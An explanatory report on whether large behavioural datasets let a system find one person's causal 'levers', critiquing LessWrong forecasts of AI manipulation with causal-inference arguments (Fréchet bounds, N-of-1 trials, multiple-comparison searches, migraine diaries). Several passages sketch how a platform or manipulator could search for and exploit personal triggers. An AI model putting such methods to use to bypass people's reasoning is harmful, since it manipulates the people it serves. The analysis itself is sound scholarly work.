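# Limits of inferring individual causal levers from large behavioural datasets

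## The claim that behavioural data reveals personal triggers

Large online platforms record what their users watch, click, buy and write, and use those records to choose what each user sees next. Some forecasts of AI manipulation rest on this fact and on the assumption that a system with enough data about one person can find what reliably moves that person. In this report, an individual causal lever is something a system can do that reliably changes one particular person's behaviour and has a larger effect on that person than on people in general.

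Someone who finds a lever can use it to persuade, by giving reasons the person can inspect, or to manipulate, by bypassing or exploiting the person's reasoning. The main concern in the forecasts, including those of superhuman persuasion, is manipulation. Finding the lever is the same statistical problem in both cases.

### The forum posts

A writer who posts as trevor on LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI risk, states the assumption unusually boldly. In *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*, trevor (2023) argued that companies and governments already research and steer human thought on a large scale. The post appeared on 4 November 2023 and was also published on the Effective Altruism Forum. trevor's longer essay, *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*, was online by 24 October, and a third post, *Helpful examples to get a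 sense of modern automated manipulation*, followed on 12 November.

In its strongest form, the claim starts from news feeds, which show billions of people the same kind of screen and record how each one reacts. A user's thumb speeds up and slows down while scrolling past a post, so every post leaves a small curve in the data, and sensors can add heart rate, eye movements and facial expressions. A few milliseconds of hesitation over a post is noise in one person's record, but trevor argues that across billions of hours of records, such hesitations begin to correlate with beliefs, moods and later actions.

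A platform that wants to move a particular person can then look up people who resemble the target and see what worked on them. It can also run trials, because it decides what appears in the feed. trevor expects the platform to use a bandit algorithm, which keeps trying options and shifts towards those that have worked. The platform doesn't need a theory of why a combination of posts works, and a high failure rate does little harm because trying again takes almost no effort.

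The posts support this picture mainly by reasoning about what powerful organisations could do and would want to do. *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks* places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that minds are safe, and trevor admits in the post to being unable to run the search for lack of the data. The scenarios in *Helpful examples to get a sense of modern automated manipulation* are labelled "hypothetical". The same post predicts with 95% confidence that American, Russian or Chinese companies or agencies used similar methods to steer opinion on Covid or the war in Ukraine. trevor rightly points out that evidence could prove this wrong, but the prediction is not evidence that it happened. trevor also writes of manipulation becoming ten times more effective every four years, but gives no measurement to support the figure.

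None of the three posts includes a case in which somebody found one person's lever in that person's data and then showed that it worked. In the leading example, the "clown attack", an attacker makes an idea look low-status by arranging for foolish people to be its loudest supporters. trevor presents this as exploiting a weakness that nearly all humans share. If so, an attacker can use it without knowing anything about the individual.

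### A causal map of beliefs

The closest thing to a worked demonstration is a survey about vaccines. According to *Helpful examples to get a sense of modern automated manipulation*, machine learning can probably already "map the internals of the human mind" by drawing causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from each belief to the beliefs it influences. The post takes this idea from Zack M. Davis, another LessWrong writer, who was discussing real research.

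For *Articulating lay theories through graphical models* (2018), Powell, Weisman and Markman paid 1,200 people to rate statements about vaccines, diseases, medicine and parenting. They kept the 1,130 who passed the attention checks and turned each person's answers into 14 scores, such as distrust of medicine and intention to vaccinate. An algorithm then searched for a graph that fitted the correlations among the scores.

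Correlations can sometimes hint at the direction of causation. Suppose trust in doctors and fear of measles are unrelated to each other, but each correlates with the intention to vaccinate. A natural explanation is that both influence the intention. An algorithm can combine many such patterns to fill in a good part of a causal graph.

The resulting graph predicted very well. Powell and colleagues held back a fifth of the sample, predicted each of those people's scores from their other 13, and found an average correlation of 0.825 between prediction and answer. The graph is much weaker as a map of causes. The researchers had ruled out some arrows in advance, so that a broad worldview could influence a specific claim about vaccines but never the reverse. They could not determine the direction of three other arrows from the data, so they chose arbitrarily, expecting the choice to make no real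 difference to the predictions. But the direction matters greatly to anyone who wants to intervene, because reducing distrust will reduce fear if distrust causes fear, but not if fear causes distrust.

The graph also describes the sample as a whole. Powell and colleagues compared people at a single moment and fitted one set of coefficients for everybody. In such a linear model, raising a given belief by one point has the same effect on every person's intention. The model may help a health authority choose a campaign, but its form cannot represent causal levers that differ between individuals.

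Small effects make the method even harder to use, as a commenter pointed out under another LessWrong post, *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal*. In the example above, the inference depends on a correlation of zero between trust in doctors and fear of measles. Suppose instead that trust influences intention and intention influences fear, each with a strength of 0.1. Trust and fear would then have a correlation of about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which the algorithm would have to distinguish from zero. Measurement error or an unrecorded common cause can easily produce a discrepancy of that size. Scrolling speed is also a much more indirect measure of what somebody believes than the carefully tested questionnaires used in the vaccine survey.

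### The first reply

Readers objected in the comments on *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*. One called the brain "a noisy physical organ", too chaotic to predict even from an enormous record of behaviour. This commenter pointed to social priming, the theory that subtle cues steer what people do next, which failed when researchers repeated the experiments. If such cues fail in a laboratory, the commenter argued, they would fail in a home full of sensors too. The commenter also cited advertising, where companies have strong reasons to predict and influence purchases and hold a great deal of data, but still target people poorly.

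trevor answered that most advertisers lack the data that the largest platforms and intelligence agencies hold, and that those organisations would keep quiet about what they could do. Human thinking is sloppy, on this view, but sloppy in consistent ways. Bad advertisements prove little either, because users who feel watched tend to leave, which gives a platform a reason to show them badly matched ones.

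Both sides claim too much. Chaos in the brain does not rule out levers, because behaviour can be unpredictable on each occasion and still have a stable average, just as a loaded die lands on six more often than on any other number although nobody can predict the next throw. Under trevor's account of bad advertisements, accurate targeting would support the claim, but inaccurate targeting would not count against it. The essay had described human weaknesses as "zero days", a security term for software flaws that the maker does not yet know about and an attacker can exploit. After the exchange, trevor agreed that the term was misleading, because human weaknesses are "very squishy and unreliable". This concession matters because an individual causal lever must, by definition, be reliable.

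Much of the argument about advertising also concerns the ability to predict behaviour rather than the ability to change it. A badly matched advertisement suggests that a company failed to predict what someone wants, while a well matched one would show only that it had predicted correctly, not that the advertisement changed anything. *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks* itself quotes Mark Andrejevic, a scholar of surveillance, who wrote in 2014 that much would depend on whether marketers and state agencies could turn the power to predict behaviour into an ability to manage it. He called this a bet they were making.

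### Predicting behaviour and changing it

If a woman buys a coffee at the station every weekday at eight, the café's app can predict her next purchase almost perfectly. But if the app sends her a discount at ten to eight, she will use it on the coffee she was going to buy anyway, so the discount doesn't change whether she buys. Her colleague might drop in once or twice a week with no pattern that the app can detect, but come in nearly every time he gets a discount. The app would predict his ordinary visits badly but could influence him a good deal. Detecting that influence would require data on what he does on similar days with and without a discount. A longer history of days without discounts would not help.

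Statisticians express this distinction with potential outcomes. A potential outcome is what a person would do under a given action, whether or not anyone takes that action. Let Yᵢ(A) be 1 if person i would respond after receiving message A on a given occasion, and 0 if not. Define Yᵢ(B) the same way for message B on the same occasion. The person receives only one message on that occasion, so an observer sees only one of the two values.

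A single occasion says nothing about reliability. It is more useful to average each potential outcome over many comparable occasions, which gives two response rates, pᵢ(A) and pᵢ(B). The individual effect is the difference between them:

τᵢ = pᵢ(A) − pᵢ(B)

A system that cannot observe τᵢ directly may still estimate an average for similar people. The group effect is the average individual effect among people who share recorded characteristics x, such as age and past purchases:

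τ(x) = E[τᵢ | Xᵢ = x]

Here E means an average, and the part after the bar restricts it to people whose recorded characteristics Xᵢ equal x. Researchers call this quantity the conditional average treatment effect. It can hide large differences between people. Suppose two people have the same recorded characteristics, and message A, compared with B, raises one person's response rate by five percentage points and lowers the other's by five. Their average effect is zero.

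The last quantity measures what a system could win by treating people differently. The personalisation gain is how much better the best person-specific choice does than the best single choice given to everyone:

G = E[max(pᵢ(A), pᵢ(B))] − max(E[pᵢ(A)], E[pᵢ(B)])

The first term is the average response rate when each person gets the message that works better on them. The second is the average response rate when everyone gets the message that works better overall. A message can be very powerful and still have a personalisation gain of zero if it works equally well on everyone.

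### A running example

Suppose a system can send a person either of two messages, and the person responds about 10% of the time. The two messages do equally well on average, but people differ in which one suits them. The individual effect τᵢ follows a bell curve across people, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. These numbers are assumptions to make the arithmetic concrete and don't come from any study.

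Under these assumptions, response rates to the two messages differ by less than 3 percentage points for about two thirds of people, and by more than 6 points for about one person in twenty. Someone one standard deviation from the average might respond to one message 10% of the time and to the other 13%.

A system that knew every person's τᵢ exactly and always sent the better message would achieve a personalisation gain of 3/√(2π), or about 1.2 percentage points, raising the average response rate from 10% to 11.2%. That is worth money to a company with millions of customers, but it gives the company very little control over any one of them, since the typical person would still ignore almost nine messages in ten.

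The gain also depends on different messages working better for different people. If message A were better by 3 points on average, with the same spread around that average, the gain would fall to about a quarter of a point, because sending A to everyone would already capture most of the benefit. Assuming larger differences between people would give a larger gain, so the real size of those differences matters a great deal.

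### Objections and answers

The 1.2-point figure is based on the system already knowing each person's effect. In practice, the system has to learn the effects from data, which is difficult for three reasons. First, when it tests many candidate triggers at once, some look effective by chance (the multiple comparisons problem). Second, an exposure and a behaviour can move together because they share a cause, without one causing the other (confounding). For example, a free evening can lead somebody both to see more advertisements and to shop. Third, a person's responses change over time (nonstationarity), so old data misleads.

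The two strongest answers are already in trevor's posts. Pooling data across people lets a system learn from the millions who have seen the same messages, so it does not have to test every candidate on its target. Experimentation deals with confounding, because if the system picks the message at random, a free evening can no longer influence which one a person gets. A system that keeps experimenting can also detect when responses change.

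Pooling estimates a group effect, which may be far from the effect on the target. An experiment on the target measures that effect directly, but it can collect evidence only as fast as the person receives messages. In the running example, nine out of ten of those messages get no response.

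## What data can establish about one person's response

When the café's irregular customer comes in after receiving a discount, the app records the visit but not whether he would have come without the discount. Better sensors would not help, because the morning without the discount never happened. Nobody can therefore observe the effect of a message on one person on one occasion. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

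Holland described two ways round the problem, and both rest on assumptions that are usually untestable. A scientist can assume that something stays constant. For example, someone who flicks a switch and sees a lamp come on assumes that it would otherwise have stayed dark, as it was a second earlier. A statistician can instead estimate an average effect across many people. The average difference between two potential outcomes equals the difference between their averages, so the statistician can estimate the average outcome under message A from one group and under message B from another. But Holland warned that if effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to the person of interest, "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

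### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose a platform runs a flawless trial on millions of users. It picks message A or B at random for each user and sends it once. The response rate is 50% for A and 40% for B, so the average effect is 10 percentage points. The trial does not show how many people would respond to A but not to B.

Each user belongs to one of four types: those who would respond to both messages, only to A, only to B, or to neither. Let s be the share who would respond to both. The 50% who respond to A consist of this group and the people who respond only to A, and the same reasoning applies to B. Therefore:

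only A = 0.5 − s

only B = 0.4 − s

neither = 1 − s − (0.5 − s) − (0.4 − s) = 0.1 + s

No share can be negative, so s must lie between 0 and 0.4. The share who respond only to A can therefore be anywhere from 10% to 50%, and the share who respond only to B anywhere from 0% to 40%. Every value in these ranges fits the trial results exactly.

| How the responses pair up | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither |
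|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who responds to B also responds to A | 40% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Responses to A and B are unrelated | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Nobody responds to both | 0% | 50% | 40% | 10% |

For any two response rates a and b, the same steps give

max(0, a − b) ≤ share who respond only to A ≤ min(a, 1 − b)

Statisticians call these limits Fréchet bounds. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, derived them for medical trials and showed that the bounds are equal only if everybody or nobody responds to one of the options. A bigger trial would measure the 50% and the 40% more precisely, but it would not narrow the interval between the bounds.

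The bounds also limit how much personalised targeting can raise the response rate. If each user's type were permanent and known, the system could send B to the people who respond only to B and A to everyone else. The response rate would then rise from 50% by the share of users who respond only to B. The trial results are therefore consistent with a gain as small as zero or as large as 40 points.

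Even knowing how responses to A and B paired up would not show whether anyone has an individual causal lever. The middle row of the table could describe a population of identical people, each with a 50% chance of responding to A and a 40% chance of responding to B on any occasion. At a given moment, 20% of them would respond only to B, but next time it would be a different 20%. Nobody in that population has an individual causal lever, and the personalisation gain is zero.

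In the running example, where both messages get a 10% response on average, the standard deviation of the individual effect was assumed to be 3 percentage points. A trial with one message per person could not check this assumption. Its results would fit equally well with a standard deviation of zero, where everybody is alike, or one of 45 points, where a tenth of people always respond to A and never to B, another tenth do the reverse, and everyone else ignores both.

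### A theorem and two ways to narrow the gap

In *Shape-Preserving Treatment Effects for Functional Outcomes*, Chabassier, Olivier and colleagues (2026) studied whether data can reveal the typical shape of individual effects over time. For example, a drug's effect on body weight might be a sharp drop followed by a rebound. They proved that no calculation on the observed data gives the right answer in every population that meets the standard assumptions. The data determine how outcomes with the drug and outcomes without it are each distributed among people with the same recorded characteristics, but not which pairs of outcomes belong to the same person. The theorem also rules out recovering each person's effect, because the typical shape could be calculated from those effects.

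We can prove that data cannot determine a quantity by finding two populations that produce identical data but differ in that quantity. *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example in which half of all people would do well with a treatment and half would do well without it. The treatment helps nobody if these are the same people, but it helps a quarter of the population if the two outcomes are independent.

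Researchers can close the gap by assuming that some types of people do not exist. *A General Framework for Identifying the Joint Potential Outcome Distribution* (Koch and Imai, 2026) gives the exact conditions under which this is enough. With two messages and a yes-or-no response, at least one of the four types must be absent. The usual choice is monotonicity, which here means that everyone who responds to B would also respond to A. The share who respond only to A is then exactly 10%. But personalising messages is useful only if some people respond only to B. If there are none, as monotonicity assumes, the system may as well send everyone A.

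The assumption becomes stricter as the number of messages grows. With ten messages, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible response types, and Koch and Imai's condition allows at most 11 of them to exist.

Recorded characteristics are a more promising way to narrow the bounds. Suppose half of the users respond to A 90% of the time and to B 10% of the time, while the other half respond to A 10% of the time and to B 70% of the time. The overall rates are still 50% and 40%. Applying the bounds within each half and averaging the results puts the share who respond only to A between 40% and 50%, and the share who respond only to B between 30% and 40%. A characteristic that splits people this sharply would be very useful to a manipulator. A weaker one would be much less informative. In a group that responds to A 13% of the time and to B 10% of the time, the share who respond only to A could be anything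 from 3% to 13%.

### One average, many patterns

Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023), in *Causal quartets*, drew sets of four plots, all with an average effect of 0.1, to show how different individual effects can produce the same average. In the first set, one plot shows an effect of exactly 0.1 for everyone, and another shows effects that vary between 0 and 0.2. In the third, large positive and negative effects mostly cancel out. In the fourth, nearly everyone has an effect of zero and a few people have a very large one. The plots are thought experiments, since nobody could draw them from raw data.

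They also describe a doctor who expected a drug to raise the survival of high-risk coronavirus patients by 25 percentage points. Suppose survival rises from 30% to 55%. Among 1,000 patients, the drug might save 250 and harm nobody, or it might save 350 and kill 100. The Fréchet bounds allow up to 550 saved and 300 killed. In every case, the 25-point benefit describes the group, because each patient either lives or dies.

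Forecasts of personal triggers usually assume, roughly, that most people are unmoved and a few are highly susceptible. A small average effect in a persuasion experiment is consistent with this pattern, but also with a small and equal effect on everyone. The average alone therefore neither rules out highly susceptible people nor provides evidence that they exist.

In the second set of plots, the effect depends on something recorded before the treatment. In one plot, the treatment has no effect below a threshold, and in another, the effect is large in a middle range. A trial can detect patterns like these, but it has to be large. Gelman and colleagues note that, under some reasonable assumptions, estimating how an effect differs between groups takes 16 times as many people as estimating the average effect.

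### Adding data on what people choose

Platforms also record what users do when they choose for themselves. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argued that combining these records with data from a trial can narrow the bounds.

Their simplest example is a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save a tenth of patients and kill another tenth. If everybody survives outside the trial, where patients choose whether to take the drug, it must affect whether some of them survive, because otherwise 10% would still die. Those patients seem to base their choice on something that the researchers have not recorded.

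In the longer example, 49% of men in a trial survive with a drug and 21% survive without it. Outside the trial, 70% of men take the drug, and the survival rate is 70% both among those who take it and among those who don't.

- Takers who survive make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. According to the trial, 49% would survive if every man took the drug, and the takers already account for all of them. So every avoider would die if he took it. Since 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men are avoiders who survive, the drug would kill 21% of men.
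- If no man took the drug, 21% would survive, and the surviving avoiders already account for all of them. So every taker would die without it, and the drug saves the 49% of men who take it and survive.

From the trial alone, the drug could save anywhere from 28% to 49% of men and kill anywhere from 0% to 21%. Women have almost the same trial results, and 70% of them also take the drug, but only 27% of the takers survive, compared with 70% of the avoiders. By the same reasoning, the drug saves 28% of women and kills none.

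This method gets its information from the differences between takers and avoiders, which would normally cause confounding. It requires the trial and the outside records to cover the same population. It also assumes that a person who would choose the drug has the same outcome when a researcher assigns it. Mueller and Pearl chose their figures so that the bounds would shrink to single values. With the same trial results and slightly different choice data, Dawid and Senn got bounds of 28% to 40% saved and 0% to 12% killed.

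Dawid and Senn nevertheless called the approach "dangerously misguided". They accept the algebra, having derived the same bounds by another route, but doubt the assumptions. People who enter trials differ from people who do not, and even closely matched trials can differ. In the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, two sub-studies had nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed in important ways at the start, and outcomes for the same drug differed between them. Mueller and Pearl concede in a footnote that clinical experts rarely rely on the assumption of equal outcomes, because taking part in a study creates fears and expectations.

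The two sides also disagree about what a decision should aim at. A doctor who cannot tell takers from avoiders can treat every man, in which case 49% survive, or no man, in which case 21% do. Dawid and Senn would compare these two rates and treat. They point out that if doctors counted a death from the drug as three times as bad as a life saved is good, they would withhold it, since 0.49 is less than 3 × 0.21, and 28 more men per hundred would die. Mueller and Pearl reply, in effect, that a man has good reason to care about a 21% chance that the drug will kill him. They add that this risk is a reason for researchers to look for a marker that identifies the men the drug would kill. If doctors could then treat only the others, survival would rise to 70%.

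Later work has narrowed the dispute. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) proved that giving extra weight to harm can be a coherent preference, but acknowledged that data generally cannot determine the quantities this preference depends on. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) showed that an ordinary analysis, which considers only the results of possible experiments, always reaches the same verdict on harm once it uses the same data.

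A system designed only to maximise responses is like a doctor who only counts survivors. It should send each person the message with the higher response rate among similar people, as Dawid and Senn recommend. Knowing how many people would respond to both messages, only one, or neither would not change that choice. Mueller and Pearl's method could still show that a large group responds only to B and is worth searching for, but it would not identify the group's members. Its assumptions are also doubtful on a platform, where a user may react differently to a video they searched for than to the same video shown unprompted.

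### What repetition adds

An individual causal lever depends on a person's response rates over many occasions, not on how the responses pair up on a single occasion. Repeated exposure can reveal these rates. Suppose the platform sends message A again to the 50% who responded the first time. All of them will respond again if each person's type is permanent, but only about half will if everyone has a 50% chance of responding each time.

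An N-of-1 trial repeatedly randomises the action one person takes. *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues, 2024) presents a basic model in which the outcome on each occasion depends on the action taken then, the person's lasting characteristics, and chance influences that affect only that occasion. Under this model, the person's average outcome under A minus their average under B is an unbiased estimate of τᵢ, the individual effect averaged over occasions, and it becomes more accurate as exposures accumulate.

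The model builds in two conditions that Holland had named in 1986. Temporal stability means that the response to a given action does not depend on when it happens. Causal transience means that an earlier exposure leaves no trace that affects a later measurement. A light switch usually meets both conditions, but people often do not. Piccininni and colleagues list four complications, and the café's irregular customer could easily show all of them:

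- A discount on Monday may lead him to hold out for another on Tuesday (carry-over).
- A coffee at eight makes him less likely to want one at ten (an effect of one outcome on the next).
- A week's holiday keeps him away for days, whatever the app sends (a common cause that changes over time).
- His taste for coffee may slowly grow (a time trend).

*Personalized Oncology* (2025), which applied this framework to cancer treatment, assumed that all four were present in its data.

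Randomisation alone does not solve these problems. Suppose a discount raises the customer's chance of visiting by 30 points that day and lowers it by 10 points the next. If the app tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to send one, discount days and other days are equally likely to follow a discount, so comparing them shows a gain of 30 points. But sending a discount every day would raise his chance of visiting by only 20 points compared with never sending one. Piccininni and colleagues show that an analysis can allow for such effects if the researcher states how earlier exposures and outcomes influence later ones and those assumptions hold.

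In medicine, biology sometimes limits how long an earlier exposure can affect later results. In a study of alcohol and irregular heartbeat, *Instrumental Variable Approach to Estimating Individual Causal Effects in N-of-1 Trials* (2023) allowed for one day of carry-over because the body usually clears alcohol within 12 hours. An argument that somebody remembers has no such clearance time. Some messages cannot be repeated. A secret can be revealed to the same person only once, and a person may face the decision to resign from a particular job only once. In these cases, the system has to rely on other people's responses or on what the person did in different situations.

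Even where repetition works well, it may reveal little that is specific to one person. Dawid and Senn describe an experiment by Shumaker and Metzler that gave each volunteer two formulations of a drug in a repeated crossover. This design let the researchers estimate, for each person, how well the body absorbed one formulation relative to the other. They found no evidence that this ratio differed between people, and the average across all the volunteers was a better guide to each person's ratio than that person's own estimate.

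## Searching one person's record for triggers

In the crossover experiment, the researchers chose the two drug formulations beforehand. A system looking for one person's triggers often starts without a short list of candidates. The wording of a headline, a bad night's sleep, a message from a sister or any of thousands of other things might matter. An obvious way to narrow them down is to search the data the platform already holds.

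Suppose a platform has a year of records on one woman, with one row per day. One column gives the amount she spent online, and 10,000 other columns describe what she saw, did and heard that day. The platform calculates the correlation between each of these candidates and her spending, then selects the candidate with the strongest correlation. This procedure always selects a candidate, even if none of them is related to her spending.

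### How strong a chance correlation can be

Over n days, the correlation between two unrelated series is rarely exactly zero. It scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.052 for 365 days. Let z be the correlation divided by this standard deviation. The probability that z exceeds a given value by chance falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so among m unrelated candidates, about m × e^(−z²/2) will exceed it. The strongest candidate lies near the point where this number has dropped to one:

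m × e^(−z²/2) = 1, so z = √(2 ln m)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying by 1/√n turns z back into a correlation:

largest correlation expected by chance ≈ √(2 ln(m) / n)

For 10,000 candidates and 365 days, this gives √(18.4/365), or about 0.22. The approximation is slightly high, and an exact calculation gives 0.21. A correlation that large would be strong evidence for a candidate named in advance, because luck would produce it less than once in 10,000 tries. It isn't strong evidence here, because the system tried 10,000 candidates to find it.

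Real triggers can easily be weaker than this. In the running example, a person responds about 10% of the time. Suppose a cue is present on half of all days, and she responds on 13% of the days with it and 7% of the days without it. This 6-point difference is larger than the running example assumes for 19 people in 20, yet the correlation between cue and response is only 0.1. Among 10,000 candidates, a real trigger of this strength would rank first in about one search in fifty.

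### The price of correction

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable rate of false alarms by the number of tests. A researcher who accepts a 5% risk with one candidate would accept 0.0005% for each of 10,000. The number of days needed to detect a true correlation r is roughly

n ≈ ((z₁ + z₂) / r)²

where z₁ is the cutoff for a positive result and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. With one candidate named in advance, z₁ is 1.96, and a correlation of 0.1 takes about 780 days. With 10,000 candidates, z₁ rises to 4.56 and the search takes about 2,900 days, or almost eight years.

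| True correlation | One candidate | 10,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,100 days | 11,700 days | 15,800 days |
| 0.1 | 780 days | 2,900 days | 3,900 days |
| 0.3 | 85 days | 310 days | 420 days |

The time needed to find a trigger depends much more on its strength than on the number of candidates. Going from 10,000 candidates to a million adds only about a third to the time, while halving the correlation quadruples it. A trigger with a correlation of 0.3 would show up within a year even among 10,000 candidates. So the search can find strong triggers, but it will miss most weak ones.

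These figures assume that each day is a fresh piece of evidence. In practice, people who sleep badly on Monday often sleep badly on Tuesday, and spending comes in spells too. If a and b are the correlations between one day and the next in the two series, and these fade steadily over longer gaps, the effective number of days is

n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

When both autocorrelations are 0.5, a year of daily records is equivalent to 365 × 0.75/1.25 = 219 independent days. The largest correlation expected by chance rises from 0.22 to 0.29, and the eight years increase to 13.

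### False discoveries and inflated winners

Designers who can accept some mistakes may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the average share of a system's findings that are false. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 candidates are real triggers, each with a correlation of 0.1, and the days are independent. After one year, an ordinary 5% test would find about 10 of them and 500 false ones. If the system kept only the 100 highest correlations, six or seven would be real. Reducing the false share to half would require discarding every correlation below about 0.2, which would leave one candidate on average.

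The shortlist of 100 is still useful because a candidate on it is about 33 times as likely to be real as one picked at random from the full set. If the system rechecked the shortlist on a second year of data with an ordinary 5% test, about three real triggers and two false ones would pass, assuming she had not changed in the meantime.

Selection also makes the winners look stronger than they are. With one year of data, a candidate needs a correlation of about 0.235 to pass the Bonferroni test. A trigger with a true correlation of 0.1 passes in about one search in 250, when chance has inflated its estimate to an average of 0.25. Technology companies have the same problem when they test thousands of product changes. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes the winners as a mixture of good features and features with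 lucky results. It recommends shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate towards the average of the others.

### What a longer record changes

Platforms record some behaviour far more often than once a day. If the woman scrolls past 100 posts a day, a year gives 36,500 observations of whether she stops. The largest correlation expected by chance then falls to about 0.02, or somewhat more once we allow for dependence between posts. A platform can therefore learn a great deal about what holds her attention, but it learns much more slowly what makes her do rarer things, such as change banks or join a protest.

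More data also creates a new difficulty, which Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025) encountered when automating the analysis of experiments. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* describes a system that looks for whatever a treatment has changed, without a scientist naming an outcome first. A pretrained model turns each image or video into numbers, and a second network, a sparse autoencoder, converts them into thousands of features that people can try to interpret. The system then tests each feature for a difference between treated and untreated cases.

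The danger with little data is chance findings, but with a lot of data, every feature that carries even a trace of the real effect tests as significant. In one simulation, a single feature carried the effect and all the others picked up a hundredth of it. As the sample grew, standard tests flagged them all, even with the Bonferroni correction. To avoid this, Mencattini and colleagues select the strongest feature, adjust the remaining ones for it and test again, repeating until nothing significant is left.

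The researchers tried the method on 44 videos of ants that had received either a treatment or a control substance. The autoencoder produced 4,608 features, and because the sample was so small, they left out the Bonferroni correction. The search returned two features. One corresponded to grooming, which earlier work had found to respond to the treatment. The other was a black mark in the background of some videos, which all happened to come from the same treatment group. A biologist can dismiss the mark at a glance, but a system searching a person's log would need a comparable way to judge which findings are plausible, and people's triggers may be harder to recognize than grooming in ants.

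### Twelve teams and one diary

Clinical psychologists have hoped to use searches like this to choose treatments for individual patients. Bastiaansen, Kunkels and colleagues (2020), in *Time to get personal?*, gave 12 expert teams the same patient's diary and asked which symptoms his clinician should target. The patient was a 25-year-old man with depression and anxiety. He had rated 23 feelings and behaviours, such as worry, fatigue and avoiding people, four times a day for 30 days, and answered three questions about sleep once a day. The diary had 122 time points, nine of them blank.

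No two teams chose the same set of targets. One team chose none because it considered the estimates too uncertain, and the others chose 2 to 16. Seven teams picked irritability, restlessness and worry, the most popular targets. But a typical team picked nine targets, so some choices would have overlapped even if the teams had chosen at random.

Eleven teams used a model that predicts each symptom from earlier symptoms. The 23 items have 23 × 22 = 506 possible links from one item to a different item at the next time point. By the formula above, if no items were related, the strongest of these links would still reach a correlation of about 0.32 over 122 time points by chance alone. Four teams found no significant links between different symptoms and used other criteria instead, such as how severe a symptom was on average or how long it persisted.

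Small choices changed the results even when the methods were similar. Two teams grouped the items with the same technique and then fitted the same general type of model. One got three groups, found no significant links and chose nine separate items. The other got five groups, found significant links and chose one group of four items.

Bastiaansen and colleagues could not determine how much each choice contributed to the disagreement. Some of it also came from the question itself, since one team might target the patient's worst symptom and another the symptom that seemed to drive the rest. One team may have found the right answer, but nobody knew what it was, and the teams had no reliable way to tell. Their median rating of how useful their own targets would be to the clinician was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. An automated system that runs a single analysis would not reveal this disagreement.

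### Migraine triggers

Migraine suits a search better, because attacks are distinct events and patients are keen to find out what causes them. *Towards improved migraine management* (Peris, Donoghue and colleagues, 2017) analysed diaries from individual patients. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that each of 33 factors correlated with attacks in at least some of the 326 patients, but only eight did in the group as a whole. The article concluded that most patients have individual triggers that a pooled analysis misses.

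Triggers may differ between people, but chance could produce the same pattern. Testing 33 factors in 326 people means up to 10,758 tests. If no factor had any effect and each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, about 538 tests would still come out positive, or about 16 patients per factor. To show that triggers differ between people, a study would have to find clearly more links than this in the diaries, and find the same links again in each patient's later entries.

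Most of the triggers that patients suspect do not match those found in their diaries. Donoghue, Boucher and colleagues (2017), in *Self-reported triggers vs prospectively statistically determined factors associated with attacks in individuals*, cite their earlier finding that fewer than 20% of suspected triggers were associated with attacks in the same person's diary. The review *Dietary Patterns and Migraine* describes an Austrian study in which 22% to 36% of the factors patients believed to be triggers matched those derived from the data. Short diaries would miss many weak triggers, so some of the unconfirmed suspicions may have been correct.

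A diary can also mislead because of how people fill it in. Park, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Trigger Factors in Episodic Migraineurs Using a Smartphone Headache Diary*, followed 62 patients for a combined 4,579 days. The patients recorded triggers on 65.7% of headache days and 25.6% of other days. The difference may be due to triggers causing headaches, but people with a headache also have more reason to look for a trigger.

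Something that comes before a headache may also be an early symptom of the attack rather than its trigger. Karsan, Bose and colleagues (2021) examined this possibility in *Are some patient-perceived migraine triggers simply early manifestations of the attack?* If the start of an attack makes someone crave chocolate, her diary will show chocolate before the headache, but giving up chocolate will not prevent the next attack.

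Exposing people to their reported triggers tests directly whether those triggers bring on attacks. Hougaard, Amin and colleagues (2013), in *Provocation of migraine with aura using natural trigger factors*, recruited 27 patients who said that bright or flickering light or strenuous exercise triggered their attacks. All of them had migraine with aura, in which disturbances such as flashing lights accompany attacks. After exposure, three had an attack with aura and three more had one without. Four of 12 patients had a migraine after exercise, and none had one after light alone.

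A trigger that works only occasionally would often fail such a test, and a laboratory may lack something that matters at home. But an individual causal lever has to be reliable, and these patients had named the triggers they were most sure of. The experiment tested triggers that patients believed in rather than triggers found by searching a diary. According to Donoghue and colleagues, few researchers have tested suspected triggers of any kind by experiment, and those who did usually got inconsistent results.

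A larger trial on irregular heartbeat also let patients test their own suspected triggers. About 450 people took part, using a phone app and a portable heart monitor. Caffeine was the trigger they most often chose to test, but UCSF's *Only Alcohol* (2021) reports no evidence of a short-term link between caffeine and episodes, though it does report one for alcohol. Testing the triggers directly exposed a false belief that many patients shared.

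### When false positives are cheap

A manipulator does not have to publish its findings, so it can try all 100 shortlisted candidates and keep using whatever works, even if only six or seven do. This is the best reply to the calculations above, and trevor's posts contain a version of it. Research on A/B tests, in which a company shows a changed product to a random group of users, supports part of this reply.

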